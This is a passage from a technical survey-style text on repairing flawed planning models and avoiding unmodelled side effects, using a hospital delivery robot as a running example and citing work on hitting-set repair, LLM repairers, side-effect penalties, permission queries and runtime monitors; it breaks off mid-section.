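HUME cannot weigh such risks, because it records each hypothesis only as true, false or unknown and applies the same higher planning cost to all unconfirmed ones. In its implementation, handling an unconfirmed flask has a cost of 10 whether the flask might contain water or acid. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the system can be too optimistic where risk matters, and explain that language models don't yet provide reliable probabilities for their guesses. Until they do, engineers could restrict the actions a robot may use for testing. The hospital robot might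 be allowed to look into any room and pick up any cup, but need a nurse's permission before pressing a button whose effect it has only guessed.

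## Repairing the model and checking it before use

Suppose an engineer decides to give the hospital robot a proper heating action for request D, so that it doesn't have to guess what the microwave button does. She adds the predicates `warm`, `in` and `pressed`, a microwave, and the actions `load`, `heat` and `unload`. While typing the effects of `heat`, she forgets the one that matters:

```
(:action heat
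  :parameters (?b - robot ?i - item
               ?a - appliance ?r - room)
  :precondition (and (at ?b ?r) (at ?a ?r)
                     (in ?i ?a) (hand-empty))
  :effect (pressed ?a))      ; missing: (warm ?i)
```

The planner can now represent request D, but it finds no plan, because no action makes anything warm.

Bercher and colleagues define model repair as refining a given model until it satisfies a set of constraints. Learning a model from scratch often starts with little more than the names of the actions, and it usually takes a lot of data, such as long recordings of actions and the states they led to. Their survey separates repair from learning using four stages of model development. An initial model still has syntax errors, a compilable one parses but leaves out much of how the domain works, a runnable one solves at least some problems, and a proven one is ready for production.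 Learning methods start from an initial or compilable model. Repair can start at any stage, though in practice the model usually runs already. The engineer's file still produces plans that deliver trays, so it is runnable, and a single example of a working plan may be enough to fix it.

### Finding the smallest repair

The engineer has steered the robot through the task by hand, so she knows a plan that works. The robot moves to the kitchen, picks up the soup, loads it, heats it, unloads it, moves to the corridor, moves to room 4 and places the soup there. The goal is warm(soup) ∧ at(soup, room4).

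Lin, Grastien and Bercher, in *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance*, use such a plan the way a programmer uses a test case. Their program looks for the smallest set of edits that makes the plan work, where one edit adds or removes a single precondition or effect:

1. Propose the smallest set of edits that includes at least one edit from every conflict found so far. There are no conflicts at first, so the first proposal is empty.
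2. Apply the edits and run the plan.
3. If the plan works, return the edits.
4. If it doesn't, find an unmet condition and list every edit that could have met it. The list is a new conflict. Go back to step 1.

The method is named after hitting sets, which are sets with at least one member from every list. Any repair that works must hit every conflict, so no working repair is smaller than the first proposal that works.

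In the example, the first run reaches room 4 with `warm(soup)` still false. Any earlier action that handles the soup could have made it true, so the conflict contains five edits, each of which adds `(warm ?i)` to the effects of one action (`pick`, `load`, `heat`, `unload` or `place`). The program doesn't consider `move`, because none of its parameters is an item. The next proposal is one of the five edits, after which the plan works and the program stops.

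Four of the five possible repairs are wrong. If the program happens to choose `place`, then in the model, putting soup down warms it. The planner will handle request D with the five steps it uses for trays, and the robot will bring cold soup to room 4 and report success. The right repair can't be identified by its size, because all five are single edits.

A failed plan can distinguish between these edits. Bercher and colleagues describe a 2025 extension of the program that also takes as input plans that must fail. Suppose the engineer once loaded the soup, unloaded it without pressing the button, and delivered it cold. That plan includes `pick`, `load`, `unload` and `place`, so giving any of these the effect `warm` would make the failed plan succeed in the model. Only the edit to `heat` makes the working plan succeed while the failed plan still fails. A failed plan that carried the soup straight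 to room 4 would have been less useful, because it would rule out only the edits to `pick` and `place`.

The program needs some preference for small repairs, because otherwise it could delete every precondition and let the last action achieve the whole goal. But the model may contain more mistakes than the smallest repair fixes. For example, if the engineer also forgot that heating makes the bowl hot, neither test would reveal the omission. A repair that allows one plan can also rule out others that used to work, and comparing the full sets of plans before and after the repair is computationally very hard.

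Lin and colleagues planted errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of the actions in 38 benchmark domains. The program repaired all but one of 5,460 cases within half a second. About 73% of the repairs it returned undid a planted error, or 76% when it had several plans per domain. The researchers put little weight on these percentages because an engineer with a real flawed model has no list of planted errors to check against. The engineer can only judge whether a proposed repair is plausible and ask for another if it isn't.

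### How much a known plan helps

Songtuan Lin and Pascal Bercher proved in 2021 that deciding whether a given number of edits can make a given plan work is NP-complete. Checking a proposed repair is quick, since it only requires applying the edits and running the plan, but no known method finds a repair quickly in every case.

When no plan is given, making an unsolvable planning problem solvable is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most researchers believe it also contains much harder problems. Even checking a proposed repair requires solving a planning problem. Göbelbecker and colleagues proved the PSPACE result for excuses, which change the initial state but not the actions.

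Bercher and colleagues list the exact difficulty as an open question for models written with variables, such as PDDL models. The half-second running times suggest that the worst cases are uncommon in benchmarks. The engineer would do well to supply a working plan whenever she has one, which also gives her more control over the repair.

### Language models as repairers

Lin and colleagues' program treats the names `heat` and `warm` as arbitrary labels. A language model can use their meanings and would probably pick the right one of the five edits without any test.

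Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, measured this on twelve domains with planted errors. They compared each language model's edits with the correct ones. Precision is the share of proposed edits that were correct, recall is the share of correct edits that the model proposed, and F1 is their harmonic mean. They also ran test plans, some of which had to work and others to fail. The language models saw either the flawed domain alone or the domain and the test plans. The rows below use each model's higher reasoning setting, except for GPT-4o, which has no such setting.

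| Repairer | Saw the tests | Precision | Recall | F1 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting-set program | yes | .69 | .41 | .49 | 1.00 |
| GLM 5.2 | no | .93 | .83 | .87 | .82 |
| GLM 5.2 | yes | .94 | .76 | .82 | .85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | no | .61 | .89 | .69 | .65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | yes | .85 | .83 | .82 | .92 |
| GPT-4o | no | .48 | .38 | .38 | .27 |

The hitting-set program passes every test by construction but misses more than half of the correct edits. GLM 5.2 finds most of the correct edits but fails 18% of the tests on average. In the Thoughtful domain, it passed only 6% of them, as did DeepSeek V4 Pro when given the tests.

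With default settings and no tests, the best model's F1 rose from .53 in 2025 to .85 in 2026. Some of the improvement may come from memorization, because the benchmark domains are public and the models may have seen the originals in training. The researchers also left out a domain with deliberately misleading names. That seems fair for a test of whether models can use names, but engineers working in a hurry can also choose misleading names.

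Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher recommend combining the two methods but haven't built the combination yet. For the soup, a language model could rank the five edits and put `heat` first, and the program could then reject any edit that fails a test.

### Blocking a bad outcome

Sometimes a model is faulty because it allows a plan that it shouldn't. *Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, 2026) gives a planner a forbidden situation as its goal. If the planner finds a plan, the paper's programs look for a small set of edits to the model that makes the goal unreachable. In the paper's example, a bank's approval workflow can both escalate an application and approve it. The bank could require a safe client before direct approval. It could also remove the "escalated" mark from the effects of escalation, but this makes the goal unreachable only because the model no longer records that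 the case was escalated.

The researchers tried several methods on 90 problems. The quickest method deletes every effect that produces one part of the forbidden goal. It succeeded on all 90 problems, but used 47.8% more edits than necessary on the synthetic ones. Another method, which collects up to 100 plans and computes the fewest edits that block them, succeeded on 49.

Some of the edits made no sense. In a world of stacked blocks, one repair gave an action the precondition on(d, d), which means block d is on top of itself. Since this is never true, the action can never run. Another repair made a satellite's calibration action require a calibrated instrument, when only that action could calibrate it. Pozanco and colleagues point out that designers can prevent such repairs by restricting the allowed edits.

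For the hospital robot, the forbidden goal would be a lit ultraviolet lamp in an occupied room. An impossible precondition on `disinfect` would make that goal unreachable, but it would also prevent the robot from disinfecting anything. The engineer should therefore supply a plan that must still work, such as one for disinfecting an empty room.

Deleting an effect would be worse because, unlike editing a workflow, editing a robot's model doesn't change the thing it describes. If the repair removed "the lamp is on" from the effects of `disinfect`, the planner would find no way to reach the forbidden situation, but the real lamp would still turn on over the patient.

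### HYDRA

An agent can also notice by itself that its model has become wrong. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, built HYDRA, which simulates each plan in its model and compares the predicted states with the observed ones. The inconsistency score is

C = (1/n) Σ γⁱ ‖sᵢ − ŝᵢ‖,

where n is the number of steps, sᵢ the observed state at step i, ŝᵢ the predicted one, and γ a number between 0 and 1. Later differences count for less because small sensing errors build up over time.

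If C exceeds a threshold set by the designer, HYDRA searches for a repair. Each basic edit raises or lowers one parameter in the model by a fixed amount. The search simulates the old plan with each edited model, gives priority to repairs that have few edits and a low C, and stops once C is below the threshold. In one test, HYDRA had to balance a pole on a cart that had become ten times heavier. The model had the cart's mass as 1, and each edit changed it by 1, so the exact repair takes nine increases. A restricted version of HYDRA keeps the search manageable by changing only one parameter per repair.

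Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models*, tested an earlier form of the method on a simpler cart and pole. They changed two parameters at once. The planning agent's performance fell less than that of agents trained by reinforcement learning, and it returned to its best level in about 20 episodes. However, each of the two repairs printed in the paper altered only one parameter. Such a repair can make the model accurate enough to balance the pole without correctly identifying what changed.

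The hospital robot could have the same difficulty. If its thermometer shows 45 degrees when the model predicts 60, the microwave may be weaker or the bowl fuller than the engineer assumed. Either would explain the reading, but they lead to different predictions for the next bowl.

HYDRA can adjust only the numbers its designers chose in advance, so in these experiments it couldn't have invented the predicate `warm`. It does flag objects that its recogniser can't identify, but in Science Birds, a research version of Angry Birds, it mistook a new orange bird for a familiar red one.

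### Acting while several repairs remain possible

The robot may have to heat soup before anyone has settled which repair is right. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) lets the engineer mark preconditions and effects as merely possible and give each a probability, or 1/2 if she has no opinion. With K such entries there are 2ᴷ complete models. A plan's robustness is the total probability of the models in which it works.

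Suppose the engineer assigns weight 1/2 to each of two suspected requirements for heating, that the bowl is open and that it has no metal. The robot plans to heat soup in a covered metal bowl.

| Bowl must be open | Bowl must not be metal | Probability | Covered metal bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1/4 | fails |
| yes | no | 1/4 | fails |
| no | yes | 1/4 | fails |
| no | no | 1/4 | works |

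The plan violates both possible preconditions, so it works only in the one model of the four that has neither, and its robustness is 1/4. Taking the lid off raises the robustness to 1/2, and also switching to a plastic bowl raises it to 1. If the engineer were 90% sure that the precondition against metal is real, the original plan's robustness would be 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

These probabilities express uncertainty about the domain model, not chance in how actions turn out. If the microwave needs an open bowl, heating a covered one will fail every time, so repeating the action doesn't help. Nguyen and colleagues also assume that an action with an unmet precondition changes nothing, so a plan can include a second attempt by other means. That assumption is reasonable for a gripper that can't lift a heavy ball, but not for a metal bowl in a microwave, where the failed attempt can damage the microwave.

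Robustness measures only whether a plan works. Hwang and Won (2026), in *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*, also counted what each attempt costs. They simulated 24 devices with two stages, each of which accepts or rejects a combination of four switches according to a hidden rule. For each task, the controller can try one of several routes, pay for a test, or use a backup that always works and costs 8. If the stages accept with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and trying them costs c₁ and c₂, the expected cost of a route is

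c₁ + p₁c₂ + 8(1 − p₁p₂).

With c₁ = c₂ = 1.5 and p₁ = p₂ = 0.5, a route has an expected cost of 8.25, slightly more than the backup. If p₁ = p₂ = 0.6, the expected cost is 7.52, so the route is worth trying.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proposed one repair for each of the 48 rules, based on six observations per rule, and got 16 exactly right. Hwang and Won compared three approaches: trusting the proposed repair completely, giving it half the probability and spreading the rest over all repairs that fit the observations, and spreading all the probability evenly over those repairs. The table shows total costs over 1,536 tasks. In the last two columns, the controller works through 64 tasks per device and learns from each attempt.

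| Belief | Separate tasks, no tests | Separate tasks, cheap tests | Repeated work, no tests | Repeated work, up to four tests per device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the proposed repair | 9,227 | | | |
| Half on the proposed repair | 9,030 | 8,323 | 8,500 | 8,069 |
| Spread evenly | 9,264 | 8,378 | 7,960 | 7,978 |

Keeping the alternatives lowered the cost by only 2.14% on separate tasks. Costs fell on eight devices, rose on nine and stayed the same on seven. Low-cost tests helped much more, but their benefit disappeared on separate tasks when the controller's costs also included resetting and preparing the device.

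In repeated work, the even spread did better than favouring the AI's repair. A controller that half-believed a wrong repair used the backup for 741 tasks, compared with 571 for the even spread. Going straight to the backup revealed nothing about the device, so it provided no evidence to correct the wrong belief. Ordinary work exposed 16 of the 32 wrong repairs when the controller favoured the AI's repair, and 30 when it used the even spread.

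Learning by trying is acceptable when a failed attempt loses only a few points. For cases where it isn't, Brendan Juba, Hai Le and Roni Stern published a method in 2021 for learning action models that never permit an unsafe step. The method treats every fact as a precondition until it has seen the action succeed without that fact, and it includes only the effects it has observed. If the robot has watched three successful heatings, all with an open plastic bowl and the kitchen light on, it will require all of these conditions. One successful heating in the dark removes the light requirement, and the others stay until someone demonstrates that they are unnecessary.

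Every plan the learned model allows will then work in reality, if actions always have the same results and the observations are complete and correct. But the robot will also reject some plans that would have worked. For example, it heats soup only in ways that succeed in all four models above. This guarantee covers only what the vocabulary can express.

### Testing a repaired model

A repaired model may pass its tests and still fail in use, because tests on random actions can miss situations that a planner's choices lead to. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), language models wrote the rules of games as programs, and a planner used the programs to choose moves. One program left out a tiebreak rule but still agreed with the true game on every sampled move, because the rule decided only 2.5% of randomly played games. The rule decided about half of the games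 between competent players. An agent that planned without it scored 40.4% against an opponent with the full rules, compared with the roughly 49.5% expected in an equal match.

If a rule comes up in a fraction r of random games, the probability that N random games all miss it is (1 − r)ᴺ. For r = 0.025, this probability is about 36% for 40 games and 8% for 100. Multiplying it by the loss from lacking the rule gives the expected damage. More examples didn't solve the problem in these experiments. The models, from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, translated rules they had been told but didn't work out the missing one from examples, and Aguilar Martín concludes that it is better to complete the specification.

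Testing with the planner's own choices also helps. In a second game, which Aguilar Martín built as an extreme case, a faulty program made no errors in 8,156 checks from random play and then lost every game. Replacing one of 2,000 random games with a game played by a competent planner exposed four errors, enough to reject the program.

This is also the easiest way to catch the wrong repair to `place`. The planner looks for short plans, so it will use the false shortcut the first time someone asks for warm soup. Before the repaired model goes into service, the engineer should rerun all the stored plans, both those that must work and those that must fail. Then she should run the planner on a set of ordinary requests with the old and new models and read the plans that differ. Even a nurse who can't read PDDL will notice that something is wrong with a plan for warm soup that doesn't use the microwave.

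### What survives a change of vocabulary

Suppose someone proved, before the extension, that every item is always either in exactly one room or in the robot's gripper. The proof shows that `move`, `pick` and `place` all preserve this. After the extension, the robot loads the soup into the microwave, so the soup is `in` the microwave and neither `at` a room nor held. The old statement is now false, although nothing has gone wrong. The engineer has to restate it to include appliances as a third possible location, and then check that all six actions preserve the new version. If she gave the old statement to a repair program as a constraint, the program might wrongly change `load` so that the soup stays in the gripper.

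Other statements remain true but are no longer sufficient. A model without temperature couldn't express a hospital rule against carrying hot liquids, and didn't need to while the robot couldn't heat anything. Once the model includes `warm`, someone has to add the rule and decide whether soup at 60 degrees counts as hot.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, explains why this work is unavoidable. A guarantee in their framework consists of a model of the world, a specification of what is safe, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. The proof applies only to that model and specification. If the engineer adds a predicate to the model, she has to review the specification and run the verifier again, even if most of the old proof can be reused.

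Goals raise the same problem. Peter de Blanc's 2011 paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* considers an agent that replaces its model when its goals refer to the old model's states. De Blanc proposes mapping the new model's states to the old ones so that the results of actions match as closely as possible in both models, and giving each new state the value of the old states it corresponds to.

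The mapping is easy for the hospital robot. Warm soup in room 4 and cold soup in room 4 both correspond to the old state at(soup, room4), so they inherit the same value. This preserves the old goal exactly, but it leaves the robot indifferent between warm and cold soup, because the old model didn't record that the patient cares about the difference. Such a mapping can carry over preferences the agent already had, but someone has to tell the robot what people want when a distinction is new to the model.

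### Who should approve an extension

Some edits can be approved less strictly than others. Adding a precondition to an action can't make any new state reachable, so a proof that the robot never enters room 3 during isolation still holds. Removing a precondition or changing an effect can make new plans possible, and repair programs rely on these edits to make a failed plan work. A hospital could therefore let the robot add preconditions on its own and require a person's approval for other edits. Adding preconditions still requires some care, because too many may leave the robot stuck partway through a task, holding a bowl of soup with no permitted place to put it.

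Who should approve an edit to the model depends on what the edit is about. Bercher and colleagues describe RADAR, a decision-support system that lets users override parts of the planner's model, since users may know things that the model leaves out. Users can be wrong too, so RADAR treats a correction as the start of a dialogue. In the hospital, the engineer can confirm that `heat` matches what the microwave does, while the nurse knows which patients may have hot soup and whether anyone checks the bowl before they eat, so each can approve only their own part of the edit.

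A language model can draft and explain the edit, but it shouldn't approve its own work. Whoever approves the new action should review the safety rules at the same time, because a correct `heat` action can still cause a burn if those rules were written when the robot carried only cold trays.

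## Side effects the model does not describe

The engineer could repair the robot's model because something had visibly gone wrong, such as a missing plan or a bowl of cold soup. Request E, the night delivery that wakes a patient, produces no such sign. The model can represent the goal, every step of the plan has the result the planner predicted, and the robot correctly reports that it delivered the tray to room 4. Even a monitor like HYDRA's would find no difference between the predicted and observed states, because neither includes the patient.

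The engineer could add waking the patient to the model, but she can't add every such effect. Three old problems in the logic of action explain why.

### The frame, ramification and qualification problems

The frame problem is the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, ran into it while working out how a program could prove that a strategy would achieve its goal. To show that one person could phone another, they had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. The hospital robot's 32 actions and 31 facts would need about 900 such statements. STRIPS makes them unnecessary by assuming that an action changes only the facts listed in its effects, but if an engineer forgets to list an effect, the planner predicts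 that it won't happen.

The ramification problem, which Jeffrey Finger named in a 1987 thesis, concerns indirect effects. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) gives the example of an action that moves block A from block B to block C. The action's description must also list that B now has nothing on it, although this follows from the move. Listing such consequences is manageable for blocks, but in the hospital, driving makes noise, the noise passes through a thin door, and a light sleeper wakes up. The entry for `move` would have to include the final effect of every such chain.

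The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every precondition of an action. In John McCarthy's 1980 example, crossing a river in a rowboat requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and the right size, and it is always possible to think of another requirement. A precondition missing from the model can cause harm as well as failure. *Domain Concretization from Examples*, by Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang, describes a packing robot that fills each box to the top and breaks the glass because its designer didn't specify that it may stack things only on items that aren't fragile.

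In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) distinguish harms that the model can represent but the goal ignores from harms the model has no vocabulary to represent. They expect incomplete goals to become more common when the people who write them didn't build the model, as with the nurses. They also describe models that have the vocabulary but get the effects wrong.

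Adding vocabulary alone would leave request E in this last group. Suppose the engineer adds a predicate `asleep` and records that the patient in room 4 is asleep. The planner will predict that he sleeps through the delivery, because `move` doesn't list waking him as an effect. Even with a rule against waking patients, the planner would therefore allow the trip until someone added that effect.

### A door the robot should leave closed

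When the model can represent an effect, the designer can give the planner standing rules about it. Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds. Let s₀ be the state when a request arrives, and s₁ to sₙ the states after each of the plan's n actions. A plan satisfies

- dont-disturb(C) if every instance of C that holds in s₀ also holds in all the states from s₁ to sₙ
- restore(C) if every instance of C that holds in s₀ also holds in sₙ, unless the goal requires it to be false.

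Suppose the model now includes a motorised door, door4, between the corridor and room 4. The robot opens and closes it by radio. The door is closed when a nurse asks for tray1. The plan has a sixth step, opening the door, and leaves the door open because the goal covers only the tray.

Under restore(closed(d)), the planner starts with the same six steps. It then checks their effects against the rule, finds that opening the door made closed(door4) false, and adds closed(door4) as a cleanup goal. A seventh step closes the door. If the door had been open at the start, the robot would leave it open. If a nurse asks the robot to open the door, her request overrides the rule.

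Under dont-disturb(closed(d)), the robot may not open the door even briefly, so it has to refuse the delivery. This kind of rule overrides direct orders. It would suit an isolation room, but on an ordinary ward it would prevent the robot from delivering to any room with a closed door.

A rule can include exceptions. Weld and Etzioni's software agent may not delete a file unless it has a backup on tape. To free disk space when a file has no backup, the agent can back it up before deleting it or look for another way to free space. Similarly, the hospital could forbid the robot to open door4 unless a nurse is standing there, and the robot could call a nurse before opening it.

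Checking an action against the rules takes little computation, but the planner ignores the restore rules until it has a plan. If the robot can also reach room 4 through a fire door with a paper seal, the planner may choose that route before finding that the robot can't replace the seal. The planner then drops that cleanup goal. Weld and Etzioni argue that this is seldom a problem in kitchens and on computers, where most actions are reversible.

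### Preserving what others can do

Writing a rule for every door and drawer is a lot of work. A designer could instead penalise every changed fact that isn't part of the goal. One difficulty is choosing which state to compare against. Dario Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that an agent penalised for any difference from the initial state would also resist changes made by other people. If a nurse opened a window during the delivery, the robot would have a reason to close it.

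The number of changes is also a poor measure of harm, so *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues) considers what other agents can still achieve after the plan. In its example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches. Animals can't cross the oil, so the direct route prevents a beaver from reaching a tree or some wood, and a raccoon from reaching a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares, and cleaning the right ones leaves only one of these three goals unreachable.

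The planner minimises

Σ w(g, i) · b(g, i),

where the sum runs over a list of goals g and agents i. The weight w is the importance of the goal, and b is 1 if the agent could reach the goal before the plan but can't afterwards, and 0 otherwise. To find b, the planner saves the state at the end of the robot's plan, lets each agent try to reach its goal from there, and restores the saved state before the next attempt.

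The table shows three of the test problems, all with weights of 1.

| Problem | Goals blocked by the ordinary plan | By the plan with the fewest changed facts | By the goal-preserving plan | Ordinary planning (seconds) | Goal-preserving planning (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck and wildlife | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 38.0 |
| Painting floor tiles | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 97.2 |
| Storing crates | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 16.2 |

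In the wildlife problem, minimising the number of changed facts reduced it from 17 to 13, but the plan still blocked all three goals. The ordinary plans for most of the other problems blocked no goals, so the tests show that the method can work but not how often a robot would need it.

The list also has to include the goals of people who can't undo a side effect themselves. If the robot leaves door4 open, a nurse who wants it closed can close it, but a patient who can't get out of bed cannot. If the designer lists only the nurses' goals, the robot has no reason to close the door.

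### Asking which features may change

The robot can also treat every feature as off limits until someone gives permission. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, sort features into free ones the agent may change, locked ones it may not, and unknown ones it treats as locked until it has asked. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The fastest route dirties a carpet, and others require moving a box or opening a door.

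Before choosing a question, the agent works out which unknown features matter. It plans as if it could change all of them and notes which ones the plan changes. Then it plans again with different combinations of those features held fixed, until no new features turn up. In the example, this leaves the carpet, two boxes and one door. The robot doesn't need to ask about a third box or another door because no best plan would change them.

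Suppose the hospital robot has a permitted route to room 4 that takes ten minutes. Crossing a freshly mopped floor would take four. Going through a closed door would take seven, or five if the robot could also push a trolley aside. The robot may ask about only one of these features. The table shows how many minutes it could lose by asking each question instead of the best one for that case.

| Question | If only the floor is allowed | If only the door is allowed | Largest loss |
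|---|---|---|---|
| "May I cross the wet floor?" | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| "May I open the door?" | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| "May I move the trolley?" | 6 | 3 | 6 |

This loss is the regret, and the minimax-regret question is the one whose largest possible loss is smallest, so the robot should ask about the floor. If it may ask about two features, it should ask about the floor and the door. It then loses at most two minutes, which happens if the door and the trolley are allowed but the floor isn't.

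Unlike the ranking by expected value described earlier, this method needs no probabilities. That helps on a new ward, but a robot that knows the nurses nearly always forbid wet floors would do better to use that knowledge and ask about the door.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated rooms with ten carpets each. It always found as good a question as exhaustive search did, and took less time. Its advantage over a simpler method, which builds a question step by step without revisiting earlier choices, was largest when many features mattered and the agent could ask about only a few of them.

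They also considered doors that the robot may open as long as it closes them afterward. Closing a door took only one extra step, so the robot gained little by asking whether it could stay open and did better to ask about the carpet. A hospital robot with a rule to leave doors as it found them could likewise save its questions for other things.

If no permitted route exists, the robot can't start until someone answers. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, tries to minimize the average number of questions needed to find a safe plan or prove that none exists. At three in the morning, the robot may get no answer and leave the tray in the kitchen. Taken literally, the rule would also forbid it to drain its battery or make noise, so someone has to mark such features as free to change before it can move.

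The robot can't ask about the patient's sleep in this way, because the model has no such feature.

### Learning about harm from feedback

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives three reasons why an agent may not know about a harmful side effect. Designers find such effects hard to identify in advance, the agent may work in a different setting from the one they tested it in, and people object to different effects. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner sucked in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem that became known only once people in Asia were using such robots.

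Side effects that stop the agent from finishing its task are easier to identify than those that don't, such as waking the patient. An agent may also observe an effect without recognising it as harm, as when a robot sees the scratch it has made on a wall but doesn't know that anyone minds.

Some side effects cannot be seen. If the hospital robot takes the soup out of the kitchen, the nurse who left it there may still think it is there. The robot's model represents where the soup is but not where the nurse thinks it is. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) studies such changes in what people know or believe and extends an existing learning method to avoid some of them.

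An agent that can't predict a harm may still learn about it from people. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a method in which the agent collects feedback, uses it to predict the penalty for each action in each state, and plans again to keep the total penalty low. A limit called the slack sets how much worse the agent may do at its own task to reduce the penalty. If the direct trip to room 4 takes five minutes and the fastest harmless one takes eight, avoiding the harm completely requires a slack of three minutes.

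The researchers compared several kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | What the person does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties | Rates the harm of randomly chosen actions | People can rarely give exact numbers |
| Strict approval | Rejects every action with a side effect | The agent can't tell mild harm from severe |
| Lenient approval | Rejects only severe harm | The agent never learns about mild harm |
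| Correction | Stops the agent and gives it a better action | Someone has to watch all the time |
| Demonstration | Does the task herself | The agent learns nothing about situations she didn't encounter |

In simulations of pushing a box past a rug and driving past puddles, corrections needed the fewest examples. Strict approval greatly reduced the harm after 500 questions. Demonstrations sometimes failed, even when there were many.

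All of this depended on the agent's state including the cause of the harm. When the researchers removed the type of floor surface from the box-pushing agent's state, it could no longer properly learn where pushing was harmful. The hospital robot has the same problem because its model doesn't include the time of day. If a nurse approves the trip to room 4 at noon and rejects it at night, the robot receives contradictory feedback about what looks like the same action in the same state. It may stop delivering lunch or keep waking the patient at night.

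Someone also has to notice the harm and connect it to the robot. A patient who is tired at breakfast may not know what woke him, and the nurse who hears his complaint may not know about the delivery.

Sharma and colleagues have the robot infer the missing predicate. In their packing example, the robot's plan puts two items in one box and takes five actions. A teacher's plan takes six because it uses a second box to protect a fragile item. The robot assumes that the teacher always chooses the shortest plan that works, so it treats the extra action as a sign that its own model is incomplete. It then searches for the fewest new predicates and changes to its actions that would make the teacher's plan the best one. It may find that stacking requires some unnamed property that the fragile item lacks.

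In simulations, plans made with such additions succeeded more often without using many more resources. The hospital robot might learn this way from a nurse who takes a longer route at night. But nurses also sometimes take a detour to chat with colleagues, and the robot would then invent a property to explain the detour.

### Showing the plan to someone first

A person who sees the plan beforehand can prevent harm that the model can't represent. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen and colleagues point to a planner from 2012 that offers the user several different plans to choose from. A nurse who knows that the patient is asleep could choose "leave the tray at the nurses' station" over "deliver to room 4 now". This works only if the planner includes such an option, and reading plans takes time that nurses may not have.

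A language model could read the plans for her and warn her about the sleeping patient, because its training includes everyday knowledge about hospitals. It wouldn't be reliable enough on its own, since the language-model agents in AgentAbstain did poorly on tasks with serious consequences that the user might not have considered.

### Changing the surroundings instead

Sometimes it is easier to change the building than the robot. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, have the agent show a person some of its usual routes. The person then picks the change to the surroundings with the highest value of

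(harm before − harm after) − cost of the change.

After the person changes the environment, the agent plans again. The person keeps the change only if the agent can still do its task and does less harm. For example, if a robot dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, the person can cover the rug with a protective sheet. The robot doesn't need to know what a rug is, and its route stays the same.

On the hospital ward, the nurses could put rubber mats in the corridor. If each waking counts as 5 points and the mats would prevent eight wakings a month, they would save 40 points in the first month. They would be worth buying if they cost 15 points.

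In the box-pushing simulation, a simulated person could choose from 24 changes, such as moving a vase or removing the rug. After seeing at most five of the robot's routes, the person found a change that prevented all the harm, even in rooms where no route avoided the rug. An agent that learned from feedback didn't prevent all the harm, partly because its state didn't include the rug. In a driving simulation with up to 300 cars, reducing speed limits or filling potholes also greatly reduced the harm, without separate feedback for each car.

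Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also surveyed people about a household robot and a self-driving car, with 180 valid responses for each. About 74% were willing to put down a protective sheet for the robot, and 64% of those would pay $10 for it. For the car, 92.5% were willing to install a sensor that detects potholes and limits the speed, and 62% would pay $50. The products were hypothetical, so actual use may be lower.

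The method is meant for harm that is undesirable but not dangerous, because the person acts only after seeing what the robot does. A change that helps with one robot can also get in the way of others. Rubber mats would make the night deliveries quieter, but a patient with a walking frame might trip over them.

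## Falling back when the model fails during execution

Suppose the hospital robot has a working heating action and is taking hot soup to room 4. Halfway along the corridor, it comes to a row of empty beds that its map doesn't show. It can no longer simply refuse the request, and if it asks for instructions, it still has to do something with the soup while it waits.

The robot needs a fallback, and a system for falling back has four parts:

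1. A monitor compares observations with the model's predictions.
2. A switching rule determines when the robot abandons the plan.
3. A fallback action takes the robot to a safe state or keeps it in one.
4. A resumption condition determines when normal planning can start again.

HYDRA's inconsistency score is a monitor of this kind. HYDRA responds by repairing its model, but a moving robot also has to do something safe during the repair.

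### ModelPlex

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives monitors from a safety proof. An engineer first models a machine's controller and physics, then uses a theorem prover to show that the modelled machine always stays safe. The proof covers the real machine only while it behaves like the model, so ModelPlex generates monitors to check that it does.

Their running example is a water tank that must not overflow. The tank holds m litres and contains x. A controller sets the flow f, in litres per second, at least once every ε seconds, and the pipes can add or drain at most one litre per second. The proof allows any flow that satisfies

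−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε,

and the model predicts that the level after t seconds will be x + ft. If a 10-litre tank contains 9.5 litres and the controller runs every two seconds, the highest permitted inflow is 0.25 litres per second.

ModelPlex generates three monitors:

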